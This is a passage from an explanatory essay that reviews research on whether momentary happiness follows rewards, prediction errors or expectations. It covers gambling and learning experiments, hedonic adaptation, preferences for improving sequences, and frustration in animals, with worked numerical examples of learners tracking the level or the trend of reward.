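Work on risky choices supports the idea that a person's neutral point need not be the outcome they expected. Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference Point Theory*, find that people can feel good or bad about the reference point itself, the level they use to judge gains and losses. People who feel good about it are often more sensitive to losses, while those who feel bad about it often care more about gains.

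Someone who feels good about the expected outcome can therefore get a little less and still feel good. In the gambling experiment, it took a win of $8 instead of $32 to bring the average feeling down to neutral. To show that people are displeased with good outcomes more generally, researchers would have to find how large a shortfall must be to cancel the pleasure of the outcome, and check how often real shortfalls are larger than that.

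## Does feeling follow how much one gets, or how it compares with what was expected?

Feeling depends on both, but nobody has established the proportions. When people rate their feelings while playing for small sums of money, the ratings are usually higher when the reward is larger and lower when they expected more. In two experiments by the same researchers, prediction errors accounted for half of the effect in one and 4 per cent in the other. The fitted equations alone also can't show that a good outcome feels bad, because they describe how far ratings move, not which rating is neutral.

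### An equation for momentary happiness

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, had 26 people in a brain scanner choose 150 times between a sure option and a gamble. After every two or three choices, the participants moved a slider between "very unhappy" (0) and "very happy" (100) to report how happy they were at that moment. This equation fitted the ratings best:

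happiness after trial t = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over every trial j up to the current one. CR is the sure reward, if the person took it. EV is the gamble's average value, if the person gambled, and RPE is the prediction error on the gamble. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ fix how much each of these counts, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older trials count for less. (It has the same symbol as the discount factor but does a different job.)

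The forgetting factor averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago had 8 per cent of the effect of £1 just won. On average, the equation accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings.

Daswani and Leike give the average weights from the scanner as 0.52 for sure rewards, 0.35 for expected values and 0.8 for prediction errors. Suppose somebody takes a gamble worth £1 on average and it pays 60p. The effect on happiness is

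0.35 × 1 + 0.8 × (0.6 − 1) = +0.03

This is much less than the +0.35 from a gamble that pays exactly £1, but still just above the baseline. With these weights, a win pushes happiness below the baseline only if it is less than about 56 per cent of what the person expected. Applying the equation to a win that is smaller than expected goes somewhat beyond the gambles that Rutledge and colleagues illustrate, in which the worse outcome is nothing or a loss.

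The same effect can be written as 0.35 × reward + 0.45 × error, which would mean that people respond partly to what they get and partly to how it compares with what they expected. But the expected value may instead count because taking a £1 gamble is good news, raising the person's expectations from nothing to £1. There would then be two prediction errors, a pleasant one at the choice and an unpleasant one at the outcome. Both readings predict the same ratings, so the ratings alone can't show which is right.

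### Earnings rose and happiness didn't

The participants in the scanner started with £20 and finished with £28.51 on average. Their happiness was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a change that was not statistically significant. Rutledge and colleagues conclude that happiness depends on whether things are going better than expected, rather than on how well they are going.

The flat ratings are weaker evidence that feeling depends on expectations than they seem. If the pleasure of each win fades within ten trials, happiness won't climb as winnings accumulate, even if expectations play no part. *Dissecting the links between reward and loss, decision-making, and self-reported affect* also found no evidence that a higher average rate of earning made people feel better, though they did feel better after positive prediction errors. But the task was short, and the researchers warn that longer-term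 mood might behave differently.

A further experiment with 21 people is better evidence that expectations matter. On half of the gambles, the screen showed only that the outcome had been added to the total, not what it was. This let Rutledge and colleagues separate the effect of choosing a promising gamble from the effect of comparing its outcome with what was expected. People were happier when they had chosen a gamble with a higher expected value, even if they never saw the result. When they did see it, happiness rose with the reward and fell with the expected value, which is consistent with people responding to the difference. However, the equation with prediction errors fitted only slightly better than one with rewards (a median r² of 0.43 against 0.39).

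Rutledge and colleagues then put a shorter version of the game on smartphones, where 18,420 people each made 30 choices and rated their happiness 12 times. The researchers divided the players into 92 groups of 200, and all three weights were positive in every group. *The continuous and changing impact of affect on risky decision-making* reports the same pattern with the same kind of equation. People felt better when expected value and prediction errors were higher.

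### Three theories that fit equally well

Daswani and Leike tested their own definition of happiness, the temporal-difference error, on the smartphone data. They dropped 762 players who never changed their rating, which left 17,658. They assumed that players expected the better of the two options on each trial, and that they expected future trials to pay the average of what they had received so far. They then compared the predictions with the players' ratings:

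| What happiness follows | Mean correlation with ratings |
|---|---|
| Prediction errors only | 0.56 |
| Prediction errors, with losses counting for more | 0.60 |
| Rutledge and colleagues' equation | 0.60 |
| Reward only, with older rewards fading | 0.59 |

These differences are small, and the correlations varied between players with a standard deviation of about 0.3. Daswani and Leike call the test inconclusive. An average trial was worth only 5.5 points, while a player could win or lose up to 220. If people expect almost nothing, the prediction error nearly equals the reward, so the two theories make nearly the same predictions.

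A single gamble has a similar problem. If it pays 72 points or nothing, the player gets either a good outcome and a positive prediction error or a bad outcome and a negative one. The game contained few, if any, of the cases that matter here, in which a person gets something good but less than expected, and a bigger sample of the same gambles wouldn't help.

### The size of the prize and the surprise of winning

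Blain and Rutledge, in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (2020), used a car race to separate rewards from prediction errors. Seventy-five people chose between two cars, one of which had an 80 per cent chance of winning. In the stable version this was always the same car, while in the volatile version the better car changed every 20 races. Each car also had a random prize, shown before the choice and unrelated to the car's chance of winning.

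Suppose a player thinks a car has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and it wins. The ordinary prediction error is 20 − 16 = +4 if the prize is 20 points and 80 − 64 = +16 if it is 80 points. In both cases, though, the player's estimate of the car's chances was off by 1 − 0.8 = +0.2. Blain and Rutledge call this second error the probability prediction error. It is the one that helps the player choose better next time, because the size of the prize carries no information about the cars.

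Happiness followed the probability prediction error. People were about as happy with a small win as with a large one, and happier if the win surprised them. The best equation also included the estimated chance of winning, because a higher chance by itself made people a little happier. This equation accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in ratings in the stable version and 62 per cent in the volatile one.

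This is quite strong evidence against the idea that people feel better in proportion to what they get. They still responded to good and bad outcomes, rating their happiness at about 64 after a win and 34 after a loss, which brought no points. Nobody won a smaller prize than the screen had promised, so the experiment can't show how someone feels when they expect 80 points and get 60.

The volatile race also gives a reason to doubt that feeling is simply the learning signal. When the better car kept changing, people's learning rates rose from 0.16 to 0.47, so older races counted for less in their choices, but those races affected their happiness as much as before.

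In a study outside the laboratory, where the stakes are higher, Villano, Ezie and colleagues (2020) found that students' emotions over time were more strongly linked to how an exam result compared with their prediction than to the result itself.

### Only shortfalls, and only after a free choice

Forbes and Bennett (2023), in *The Effect of Reward Prediction Errors on Subjective Affect*, asked whether positive and negative errors have the same effect on feelings. In two online experiments, a total of 300 people made risky choices and rated their feelings often. The equation included the amount of the reward as a separate term, so the estimated effect of prediction errors covered only what the reward itself did not explain.

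Negative prediction errors made people feel worse than the reward alone would predict, but positive ones had no significant effect. If this is right, someone who gets 6 after expecting 10 feels worse than someone who expected 6, while someone who gets 10 after expecting less feels about the same as someone who expected 10.

Bell's theory of disappointment also lets a shortfall count for more than an equal excess. This asymmetry matters even for an agent with perfectly accurate expectations. Suppose its feeling equals the reward minus half of any shortfall, so that an excess adds nothing beyond the reward itself. A sure 10 then feels like 10, while an even gamble on 8 or 12 feels like 7 or 12, which averages 9.5. The agent therefore feels slightly worse on average in an unpredictable world, even though its prediction errors cancel out and the average reward is the same. It would still never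 feel bad, because even the worse outcome feels like 7.

Negative errors also had this effect only under certain conditions. In the first experiment, people sometimes chose freely and sometimes had to take the option they were given, and negative errors had the effect only after a free choice. In the second, people sometimes saw what the other option would have paid, and negative errors had the effect only when they didn't see it.

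A forced choice that pays 6 instead of the expected 10 produces the same prediction error as a free one, so the error alone can't explain why people seemed to feel worse only after free choices. Perhaps they felt responsible for the outcome, which is closer to regret than to disappointment. When they could see the other option's result, they may have compared their own result with that instead of with what they had expected. However, a weak effect in forced trials could easily have been missed.

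### How much does each theory explain?

Parr, Madlon-Kay and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the relationship between affective valence and reinforcement learning*, tried to measure how much reward, prediction errors and comparisons with the other option each contribute. This is hard because all three theories predict that a bigger reward feels better. They differ in what else should matter:

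- If feeling follows reward, the expectation should make no difference.
- If it follows the prediction error, an extra dollar of expectation should lower the rating by exactly as much as an extra dollar of reward raises it.
- If it follows the comparison with the other option, an extra dollar from that option should lower the rating by the same amount.

Suppose getting an extra dollar raises a rating by 8 points, and expecting an extra dollar lowers it by 3. The prediction error accounts for the 3-point drop and 3 points of the rise, and reward accounts for the other 5. So of the 11 points of total movement, 6 come from the error and 5 from reward. Parr and colleagues made this calculation with seven quantities at once, such as the expected reward of each option and the outcome of each.

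In the first two studies, people chose between pairs of pictures, saw what both pictures paid, and learned over time which ones paid best.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 79 students | 191 people online |
| Possible outcomes | From −$5 to +$5 | −$2 or +$2 |
| What they rated | Their feelings in general | How the picture or outcome made them feel |
| Share explained by reward | 18% | 71% |
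| Share explained by prediction errors | 50% | 4% |
| Share explained by the other option | 24% | 9% |

All three contributed in both studies, with a probability above 99 per cent, but their shares were very different. Parr and colleagues had expected reward to count for more in Study 2, because asking how winning $2 makes you feel directs attention to the $2. When the question is how you feel in general, what you had been hoping for can affect the answer more.

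That is plausible, but the task changed along with the question. Study 2 had only two possible outcomes, so every result was plainly a win or a loss, which may have made expectations less important. An experiment that changed only the question would settle this. Daswani and Leike noticed something similar in the smartphone data, where most players' forgetting factors were close to 0 or 1. They suggest that some players were reporting how they felt about the latest result and others how they felt about the whole game.

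In Study 1, the part of people's feelings that reward explained came mainly from the moment of choice, when they felt better after choosing a picture they expected to pay well. The outcome affected their feelings mostly through how it compared with the expected reward and with the other picture.

A third study, with 421 people, changed expectations without changing the reward. At the start of each trial, a box on the screen showed either a win or a loss of $2. The person then chose a picture and had an even chance of getting the picture's outcome or the amount in the box. The picture's outcome was only a win of 5 cents, nothing, or a loss of 5 cents.

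If the box shows +$2, a person should expect about $1, so a picture that pays 5 cents pays 95 cents less than expected. If the box shows −$2, the same 5 cents is $1.05 more than expected. People felt worse about a picture's outcome when the box amount was higher. But the picture's outcome affected their ratings more than three times as strongly, on a standardised scale, even though the box amounts were 40 times as large. This is the best evidence in these studies that how good an outcome is can affect feelings more than how it compares with what might have been.

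The shortfalls also made people less likely to choose a picture again if it had paid out while a large win was in the box, even though the box had nothing to do with the pictures. A learner that tracked only the money from each picture would not do this, so the drop in feeling seems to act as a kind of punishment. But for disappointment to count as an aversive state, people would have to be willing to give up something, such as a 5-cent win, to escape it. The experiment can't show whether they would, because they had to choose one of two pictures on every trial.

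### Compared with what?

In classical conditioning, a person sees a signal and then gets an outcome without choosing anything. The procedure separates value from changes in value, because a fully expected reward keeps its value but no longer changes what the person expects. If feeling followed changes in value, such a reward would produce no feeling.

*Affective valence tracks value rather than value updates during classical conditioning*, a preprint from Parr's group, reports three studies in which feeling followed value. It also reports that people with more optimistic expectations can feel better about the outcome they get, which is the reverse of disappointment. If this held generally, someone who expected 10 and got 6 might enjoy the 6 more than someone who expected 6.

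A second preprint reaches the opposite conclusion. *Reward Prediction Errors, Not Expectations Or Outcomes, Drive Emotional Valence* introduces the value-updating theory of emotions, in which emotions arise from signals, typically prediction errors, that a person needs to revise how much they value things. An earlier study had found evidence against this. People making perceptual judgements felt better when they expected an easy trial and when the trial was easy, but not when it was easier than they had expected.

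The preprint's explanation is that the earlier study overlooked some of the errors. A block is a long run of trials of the same kind. Suppose trials in a block are worth 5 on average, a signal promises 8 on the next one, and the outcome is 7. There are two errors:

- at the signal, 8 − 5 = +3
- at the outcome, 7 − 8 = −1

If the two errors, 8 − 5 and 7 − 8, count equally and neither has faded, they add up to +2. This equals 7 − 5, because the promised 8 cancels out. A researcher who looked only for an effect of 7 − 8 would find none, and would conclude that people care about outcomes and not about errors. When the preprint's analysis included errors relative to both the signal and the block, and how they fade over time, errors affected feeling, while expectations and outcomes had negligible effects of their own.

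But this can't be the whole explanation for the conflict, because Parr and colleagues also accounted for the average reward in the block. Reward still contributed to the ratings, and other ways of estimating what people expected from the block gave the same result. A defender of the value-updating theory could reply that people have broader expectations, about the whole experiment or about their day. That reply is hard to test, because if the expectation doesn't change during the experiment, the error is just the reward minus a constant, and the ratings rise and fall exactly as they would if feeling followed reward.

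The kind of task probably matters too. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* points out that a positive prediction error is good news in a gambling task, whereas in perception experiments, predicting correctly seems to feel good in itself. People in a perceptual task may therefore be pleased both that they were right and that the trial was easy, and a gambling task doesn't combine these two sources of pleasure in the same way.

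Teoh, Reisman and Heffner (2026) report evidence that seems to support the view that feeling follows prediction errors. People's feelings from trial to trial predicted how their beliefs about future outcomes changed, beyond what the rewards predicted, including during passive learning. Teoh and colleagues conclude that feeling tracks changes in expectations. This may be consistent with the conditioning result, because a feeling that follows the value of an outcome could still influence how much a person learns from it.

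*Affect, Learning, and Choice*, Parr's (2026) doctoral dissertation, proposes a compromise in which a feeling reflects how desirable something is relative to a comparison point, rather than the learning that follows from that relative value. The comparison point could be what the person expected, what another choice would have brought, or something else. On this view, a person who fully expects a reward can still enjoy it, as long as they compare it with something worse than what they expected.

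### An agent whose outcomes are all good

Suppose an agent's reward is either 6 or 14 at even odds, and it correctly expects 10. The competing rules give it very different lives:

| What feeling follows | After a 6 | After a 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors alone | −4 | +4 |
| Errors alone, from a pleasant baseline of 5 | +1 | +9 |
| Reward alone | +6 | +14 |
| Reward, minus half of any shortfall | +4 | +14 |
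| Rutledge and colleagues' weights | +0.3 | +6.7 |

If feeling followed errors alone and zero were neutral, this agent would feel bad half the time. In the second row, feeling follows the errors just as closely, but the agent never feels bad. The last row also depends on the baseline and leaves out the lingering effects of earlier trials.

The baseline is therefore as important as the dispute about errors, and the fitted equations don't establish what the baseline is. Rutledge and colleagues' w₀ is whatever number fits a person's ratings. Blain and Rutledge rescaled each person's ratings so that zero meant that person's own average, which may be fairly happy. Daswani and Leike acknowledge that their definition doesn't explain why some people are generally happier than others. They suggest that brain chemistry may set the baseline, or that people learn what level to call happy.

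The raw ratings of the people in the scanner averaged between 54 and 60, and successive ratings typically differed by about 17 points. An ordinary drop could therefore take someone below neutral, if neutral is the midpoint of 50. But these drops include those after losses and gambles that paid nothing, and nobody has worked out how large a drop follows a win that is merely smaller than expected.

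Forbes and Bennett's result suggests another way to avoid disappointment. If shortfalls hurt only when people have chosen freely, an agent that learns by watching and never chooses could have negative errors all its life without feeling worse. Comparison with the other option could also make the agent in the table feel better or worse. If it got 6 and saw that the other option would have given it 2, it might be pleased with an outcome that fell 4 short of what it expected.

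## Do steadily improving conditions prevent disappointment?

Steady improvement prevents disappointment only in a learner that doesn't expect it. If a learner expects roughly what it has been getting, its results exceed its expectations while things improve and don't fall below them when the improvement ends. A learner that has learned to expect improvement is disappointed as soon as progress slows, even if it is better off than ever. People adapt to many improvements, though not completely, and adapting doesn't return them to a neutral feeling.

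### Expecting the level or the rise

Suppose a reward has been steady at 50 and then starts to rise by 1 on every step. A learner that tracks only the level expects 50, gets 51 and, with a learning rate of 0.1, raises its expectation to 50.1. On the next two steps its errors are +1.9 and about +2.7. The errors level off at +10, because an error of 10 raises the expectation by 1, the same amount as the reward rises. The steady error is the rise per step divided by the learning rate, so a learner that corrected half of each error would settle at +2.

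If the reward stops rising at 150, this learner expects 141 on the next step and has an error of +9. Each later error is 10% smaller than the last, and none is negative. The learner's expectation is a weighted average of its starting expectation and the rewards it has had, so it can't be higher than the highest of these. If the reward never falls and the starting expectation is no higher than the first reward, the learner never gets less than it expects, even if the reward rises irregularly.

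The lag of 10 also prevents disappointment during modest setbacks. Suppose the reward swings by up to 5 on either side of its rising path. The learner's expectation averages over past swings, so they can raise it by at most 5, and the current swing can lower the reward by at most 5. The reward can therefore drop to the level of the expectation but not below it.

A learner that also tracks the rise has no errors once it has learned that the reward goes up by 1 each time, as long as the rise lasts. If the reward reaches 150 and then stays there, the learner expects 151 and has an error of −1, although its reward has never been higher.

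It also takes time to unlearn the trend. Suppose the learner corrects its estimate of the level by half of each error and its estimate of the trend by a tenth of each error:

| | Reward | Error when tracking the level only | Error when tracking the trend too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last step of the rise | 150 | +10 | 0 |
| 1 step later | 150 | +9 | −1 |
| 2 steps later | 150 | +8.1 | −1.4 |
| 3 steps later | 150 | +7.3 | −1.5 |
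| 5 steps later | 150 | +5.9 | −1.2 |
| 10 steps later | 150 | +3.5 | −0.3 |

The shortfalls grow at first because the learner still adds most of the old rise to an estimate that is already too high. They add up to −10, because the trend estimate has to fall from 1 to 0 and each error changes it by a tenth of the error's size. For the same reason, the learner's errors added up to +10 while it was discovering the trend, so the two totals cancel.

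Both learners look only one step ahead. An agent that also values later rewards can be disappointed more. If it expects rewards of 151, 152, 153 and so on, and learns that the reward will stay at 150 for good, the shortfalls are 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a discount factor of 0.9, they add up to 1 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.81 × 3 + … = 100, so the temporal-difference error is −100. Only 1 of this comes from the immediate reward, and the other 99 comes from lower expected rewards later. If the rise instead halves to 0.5 per step, the error is −50, although every reward from then on is higher than the one before.

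An agent that knows the odds of a rise stopping still gets less than it expected when the rise stops, as with a reward that might drop at any time. If the reward rises by 1 on each step, with a 1 in 10 chance of the rise stopping, the agent's error is +0.1 when the rise continues and −0.9 when it stops.

A learner that tracks only the level of reward, and not its trend, undervalues anything that is improving. Just before the rising reward reaches 150, it expects only 140, so it would switch to an alternative that gives a steady 145 and miss 150, 151 and everything after. Like an agent that starts with very low expectations, it avoids shortfalls but makes poor choices.

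### When a rising reward is bad news

An agent can be disappointed even if its rewards rise on every step, because those rewards can be evidence of worse to come. In an example from Daswani and Leike, Alice joins a trial of a drug that gives intense pleasure, more with each dose, but damages the quality of her life in the long run. She doesn't know whether she is getting the drug or a placebo. When the first injection makes her feel wonderful, she learns that she is getting the drug and will suffer the damage. By their definition of happiness, she is unhappy because the bad news outweighs the pleasure.

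The example works without real harm. Suppose the placebo leaves Alice with a future worth 100, while the drug gives her 5 units of pleasure now and a future worth 60. If the two are equally likely and we ignore discounting, she expects 82.5. When the pleasure comes, she knows that she will get 65 in total, so her error is −17.5, even though everything that has happened to her and everything that will happen is good.

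Later doses would produce further negative errors only if Alice were still unsure which group she was in. If she can tell from the first injection, she expects both the growing pleasure and the poorer future, so nothing in the rest of the trial surprises her. A rising reward can therefore disappoint an agent once, or a little at a time, but not indefinitely if the agent draws the right conclusion.

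Daswani and Leike add that decreasing rewards needn't mean unhappiness, since a person can be happy during hard, painful labour if they expect a harvest. This doesn't quite follow from their definition, because someone who fully expected both the pain and the harvest has a prediction error of zero while working. For the person to be happy, the labour would have to be a sign of a better harvest than they had expected.

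### The hedonic treadmill

In 1971 the psychologists Philip Brickman and Donald Campbell proposed that people react briefly to good and bad events and then return to a neutral level of feeling. They called this the hedonic treadmill, because a person who keeps pursuing happiness never gets any further. Psychologists call the return hedonic adaptation.

The best-known evidence comes from *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 people who had won large prizes with 22 who hadn't and 29 who had been paralysed in accidents. The winners were no happier than the non-winners and took less pleasure in a series of ordinary events.

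Brickman and colleagues had predicted this for two reasons. Winners get used to the new pleasures that money buys, and ordinary pleasures look poor next to the excitement of winning. Getting used to something good only reduces pleasure, and the learner that tracks the level does this without any negative errors. The contrast with ordinary pleasures is closer to disappointment, because a breakfast or a chat with a friend that was good before now falls short, though the winners reported less pleasure rather than displeasure.

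The samples were also too small to show that winning makes no difference. With 22 people in each group, researchers have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.85 standard deviations, which is large. The winners could have been noticeably happier than the others without the researchers detecting it. The researchers also had no record of how happy the winners were before they won.

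Diener, Lucas and Scollon (2006), in *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill*, point out that the results for the accident victims were less striking than people remember. Their reanalysis found that the paralysed people were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the comparison group, which most psychologists would call a large effect.

Later studies followed thousands of people for years, so researchers could compare the same person before and after an event. In a large German sample, people who married were happier for a short time and then, on average, returned to about their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to recover most of their earlier satisfaction. People who divorced or lost their jobs reported lasting changes, and for those who lost their jobs the effect persisted even after they found new ones.

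Disability had the largest lasting effect. In two national studies that followed people for an average of seven years before and seven years after they became disabled, satisfaction dropped and hardly recovered. Those with a certified disability of 100 per cent were 1.2 standard deviations less satisfied than before.

Even when people adapt completely on average, individuals can differ greatly. People who reacted most positively to marriage tended to stay above their earlier level of satisfaction for many years, while others had a lasting decline. People varied almost as much in how much their satisfaction changed as in how satisfied they were to begin with. The less satisfied people gained more from marriage. Diener and colleagues suggest that happier people had less to gain because they already had good company before they married. Another possible explanation is that the less satisfied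 people expected less of marriage.

### Is adaptation just better prediction?

Daswani and Leike attribute the hedonic treadmill to learning. After a major change, people gradually make correct predictions again, so their prediction errors average zero and their happiness returns to its baseline. This accounts for why newlyweds' extra happiness fades, but it does not easily explain the rest of the evidence.

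One problem is that prediction errors should shrink quickly. A learner with one experience a day and a learning rate of 0.1 would remove 99 per cent of its error in 44 days. Perhaps the habits of a long marriage take much longer to unlearn, and a widow keeps meeting situations in which she expects her husband. But that can hardly explain why people who became disabled barely adapted in seven years. A more natural explanation is that a disability continues to make life worse, and that people still notice this after it stops surprising them.

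Comparisons between countries suggest the same. Diener and colleagues report that the level of national wealth strongly predicts how satisfied people are, while changes in wealth have inconsistent effects. If people adapted completely to their country's wealth, only the changes should matter. But wealthy countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways, such as human rights and political stability, which may explain some of the apparent effect of wealth.

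In most of these studies, people rated how satisfied they were with their lives, and these ratings may depend more on how good their conditions are than on how those conditions compare with what they expected. Such a rating is partly a judgement. A man who uses a wheelchair may rate his life lower because he can do less, and still enjoy most of his days. Diener and colleagues leave open whether satisfaction adapts more slowly than mood. One earlier study suggests mood can recover quickly, since people with spinal cord injuries reported strong negative emotions a week after the accident but felt happiness more strongly than any other emotion two months later.

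The most important correction for the question of disappointment is that people who adapt return to a baseline above neutral. In about three quarters of the samples that Diener reviewed with a colleague in 1996, people reported more positive feeling than negative, and in a later worldwide survey, 80 per cent of respondents said they were very or quite happy. National averages from the early 1980s were all above neutral, ranging from 0.33 in Russia to 2.33 in Canada on a scale from −5 (the worst balance of feeling) to +5 (the best), with 0 as neutral.

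Baselines also differ between people, partly because of inherited temperament. Among twins who grew up apart, identical twins were much more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins. A person's baseline can change. Between the first and last five years of a 17-year period, 24 per cent of the German sample changed significantly, and 9 per cent changed by about two standard deviations or more. Negative feeling seems to have a steadier baseline than positive feeling. In an Australian study, people's scores eight years apart correlated at 0.48 for negative feeling and 0.23 for positive feeling.

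If most people feel mildly good when everything goes as expected, a small negative prediction error leaves them feeling slightly less good. The same error would feel bad to someone whose baseline mood is barely above neutral.

### Do people want things to get better?

People often prefer a series of good things that improves over one that gets worse, even if the total is the same. In a survey by Loewenstein and Sicherman (1991), 83 per cent preferred a salary that rose from $23,000 to $27,000 over five years to one that fell from $27,000 to $23,000. Someone who cares only about money should prefer the falling salary, because it pays more early on and they could invest the difference.

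Loewenstein and Prelec (1993), in *Preferences for Sequences of Outcomes*, suggest that people get used to their latest level and notice changes from it, and that decreases count for more than equal increases. Suppose someone earned $20,000 before taking the job. The rising salary brings changes of +3, +1, +1, +1 and +1 (in thousands of dollars), which add up to 7. The falling salary brings +7 and then four changes of −1, which add up to 3. If decreases count double, the falling salary's total drops to −1. On this account, the last four years of the falling salary feel like losses, even though each pays more than the old job, because each pays less than the year before.

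They also found that people care about order mainly when they see the choice as a sequence. Of 95 Harvard students, 82 preferred dinner at a fancy French restaurant to dinner at a local Greek one. Asked only about the French dinner, 80 per cent of these 82 wanted it in one month rather than two. But when they had to schedule both dinners, 57 per cent put the Greek one first.

The preference for improvement also depends on the time between events. Visitors to a Chicago museum imagined spending one weekend with an irritating aunt and another with friends. If the weekends were consecutive, 90 per cent wanted to see the aunt first. If the second weekend was six months later, only 52 per cent did.

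People also like good things to be spread out, and Loewenstein and Prelec combine the two wishes in a formula:

value of a sequence = total enjoyment + β × (sum of d) + σ × (sum of the sizes of d)

After each period, d is the enjoyment that would have come by then if it had been spread evenly, minus the enjoyment that has actually come. A positive d means that more than a fair share is still ahead. A positive β (beta) is a liking for improvement, and a negative σ (sigma) is a liking for an even spread. Let a dinner at home be worth 0, a French dinner 1 and a lobster dinner 2, with β = 0.1 and σ = −0.2:

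| Three weekends | d after weekends 1 and 2 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| French, home, home | −0.67, −0.33 | 0.70 |
| Home, French, home | +0.33, −0.33 | 0.87 |
| French, home, lobster | 0, +1 | 2.90 |
| Home, French, lobster | +1, +1 | 2.80 |

This person postpones the French dinner in the first pair but not in the second, where lobster is coming anyway. A group of 37 Yale students leaned the same way, although only 54 per cent chose French first in the second pair. The formula produces this switch only if the liking for an even spread is stronger than the liking for improvement. A person with such weights avoids decline but slightly prefers an even spread to improvement. This is some evidence that people who choose improving sequences mostly want to avoid things getting worse.

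However, the preference for improvement depends on how researchers ask. Frederick and Loewenstein (2008), in *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences*, let people create their own sequences, for example by dividing 30 free massages among eight years. About half of the sequences were flat, and the rest were as likely to decline as to improve. In another task, students compared two medical studies. The first paid $2,000 at the start and $1,000 a year later. The second paid only $1,000 at the start, and students named the later payment that would make it equally attractive. Someone who valued improvement for its own sake should have accepted less than $2,000. Only 4 of 181 students did, and the average answer was $2,711.

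Choosing and pricing even produced opposite preferences about when to eat three ounces of ketchup. In one group, 81 per cent chose to eat it the same day and get it over with. In another, only 14 per cent would have accepted less money to eat it that day than on the later dates. Frederick and Loewenstein conclude that choosing between ready-made sequences draws attention to whether they go up or down.

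They also doubt that people feel the contrasts they imagine. People who ate two jellybeans in a row expected the first to affect how much they enjoyed the second, but it didn't. Somebody eating foie gras also seems unlikely to think how much better it is than a dinner at home thirty days earlier. This weakens any inference from preferences to feelings, including that a decline from one good outcome to another is unpleasant.

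Another motive they list is that people extend the sequence in their heads. People may read 2, 3, 4 as the start of 2, 3, 4, 5, and 4, 3, 2 as the start of a longer decline, even if the researchers tell them not to. Someone who tracks the trend this way takes a rising salary as a sign of higher pay in later years, and so gets less than they expected when the rise ends.

### Satisfaction with the rate of change

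Hsee and Abelson (1991) argue in *Velocity Relation* that people's satisfaction depends on both the level of an outcome and how fast it is changing. In one of their studies, players' chance of winning a game rose or fell at one of three speeds. Players whose chances rose were more satisfied than those whose chances fell, and the difference was larger when the change was faster.

We would expect this from learners that track only the level, because their steady error is proportional to the speed of the rise. People who had learned the speed would no longer be surprised by it, and would be pleased only if the rise sped up. But a short game gives people little time to learn the speed, so the result doesn't show that a rise would still please them after ten years.

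In a questionnaire study, *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction*, Hsee, Abelson and Salovey (1991) found that the speed of change mattered more when they described the outcome as a change instead of a level, when the activity was enjoyable for its own sake, and when the person controlled the outcome. The last result resembles Forbes and Bennett's finding that shortfalls made people feel worse only after a free choice. People may therefore be more disappointed by a slowdown they caused than by one they didn't.

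### Can improvement outrun expectation for ever?

If a learner tracks only the level of reward, a steady rise in rewards keeps them above its expectation for as long as the rise lasts. But a steady rise can't last forever if rewards have an upper limit. Each error changes the learner's expectation by the learning rate times the error, so the errors over a whole life add up to the net rise in expectation divided by the learning rate. If the learner starts out expecting 0, rewards can't exceed 100 and the learning rate is 0.1, the errors can't total more than 1,000. Over a life of 10,000 steps, the average error is then at most +0.1.

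Taking breaks from high rewards doesn't get around this limit. If the learner spends a while at a reward of 6 between two long spells at 10, the negative errors on the way down cancel the positive errors on the way back up. The learner can still avoid negative errors if its rewards rise towards 100 in smaller and smaller steps, but its positive errors then shrink towards zero.

A learner that tracks the trend keeps getting positive errors only if rewards rise faster and faster. If each rise is 0.1 larger than the one before, and the learner corrects its estimate of the trend by a tenth of each error, its error settles at +1. After 1,000 steps, the reward has grown by about 50,000. A learner that also tracks the acceleration would soon predict these rises too.

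Money may lose its effect even sooner. If people respond to proportional changes in pay, so that it takes 10 per cent more to feel one unit better off, somebody who starts at $30,000 needs about $200,000 to feel 20 units better off and $3.5 million to feel 50 units better off.

People may also learn faster when conditions keep changing, as they did in Blain and Rutledge's car races. With faster learning, expectations would lag less behind rising rewards, which would give less protection from disappointment. If rewards rise by 1 per step, the steady prediction error would be about +6 at the learning rate from the stable races (0.16) and about +2 at the rate from the changing races (0.47).

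If feeling depends on the level of reward as well as on errors, as the studies of disability and national wealth suggest, then an agent can avoid feeling bad even if its reward doesn't rise faster than it expects. The learner whose reward stops rising at 150 has an error of −1. If only errors count and zero is neutral, it feels bad. If feeling is instead 0.35 times the reward plus 0.45 times the error, as in one reading of Rutledge and colleagues' weights, its feeling is 52.05, compared with 52.5 if it had expected 150.

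## What does frustration do that a plain correction does not?

Frustration can drive an animal away from a place that has stopped yielding rewards before its expectations have fully adjusted. A plain correction lowers the animal's estimate a little after each shortfall, so the animal may stay longer. This early push was probably useful to mammals, which need a lot of food. But simple rules with no aversive state can also prompt a learner to leave, sometimes with better results, so frustration's usefulness doesn't show that a learner needs it.

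### Breaking the attachment

In 1975 the psychologist Eric Klinger proposed that losing something one has been pursuing sets off a cycle of invigoration, aggression, depression and recovery that ends with giving up the goal. Papini and his colleagues apply this idea to lost rewards and call it the incentive disengagement hypothesis. They propose that frustration breaks an animal's attachment to a place or signal that no longer brings food, and the animal then searches elsewhere. Green and colleagues add that animals without such a reaction might persist with behaviour that doesn't get them what they need.

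Invigoration is the stage with the best support, which comes from the double-runway experiments. The rats' extra speed after an empty goal box disappears if researchers remove the adrenal glands, which produce corticosterone, so it seems to depend on a stress response. When rats have no second runway, they explore more after a loss.

Aggression fits the hypothesis less well, because rats sometimes fight less after a surprising loss. Defenders of the hypothesis suggest that these rats may have reached the depressed stage. Recovery also differs from what the hypothesis describes, since rats in the sucrose experiments end up accepting the weaker solution instead of abandoning it, though perhaps only because they have no alternative.

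### Why mammals?

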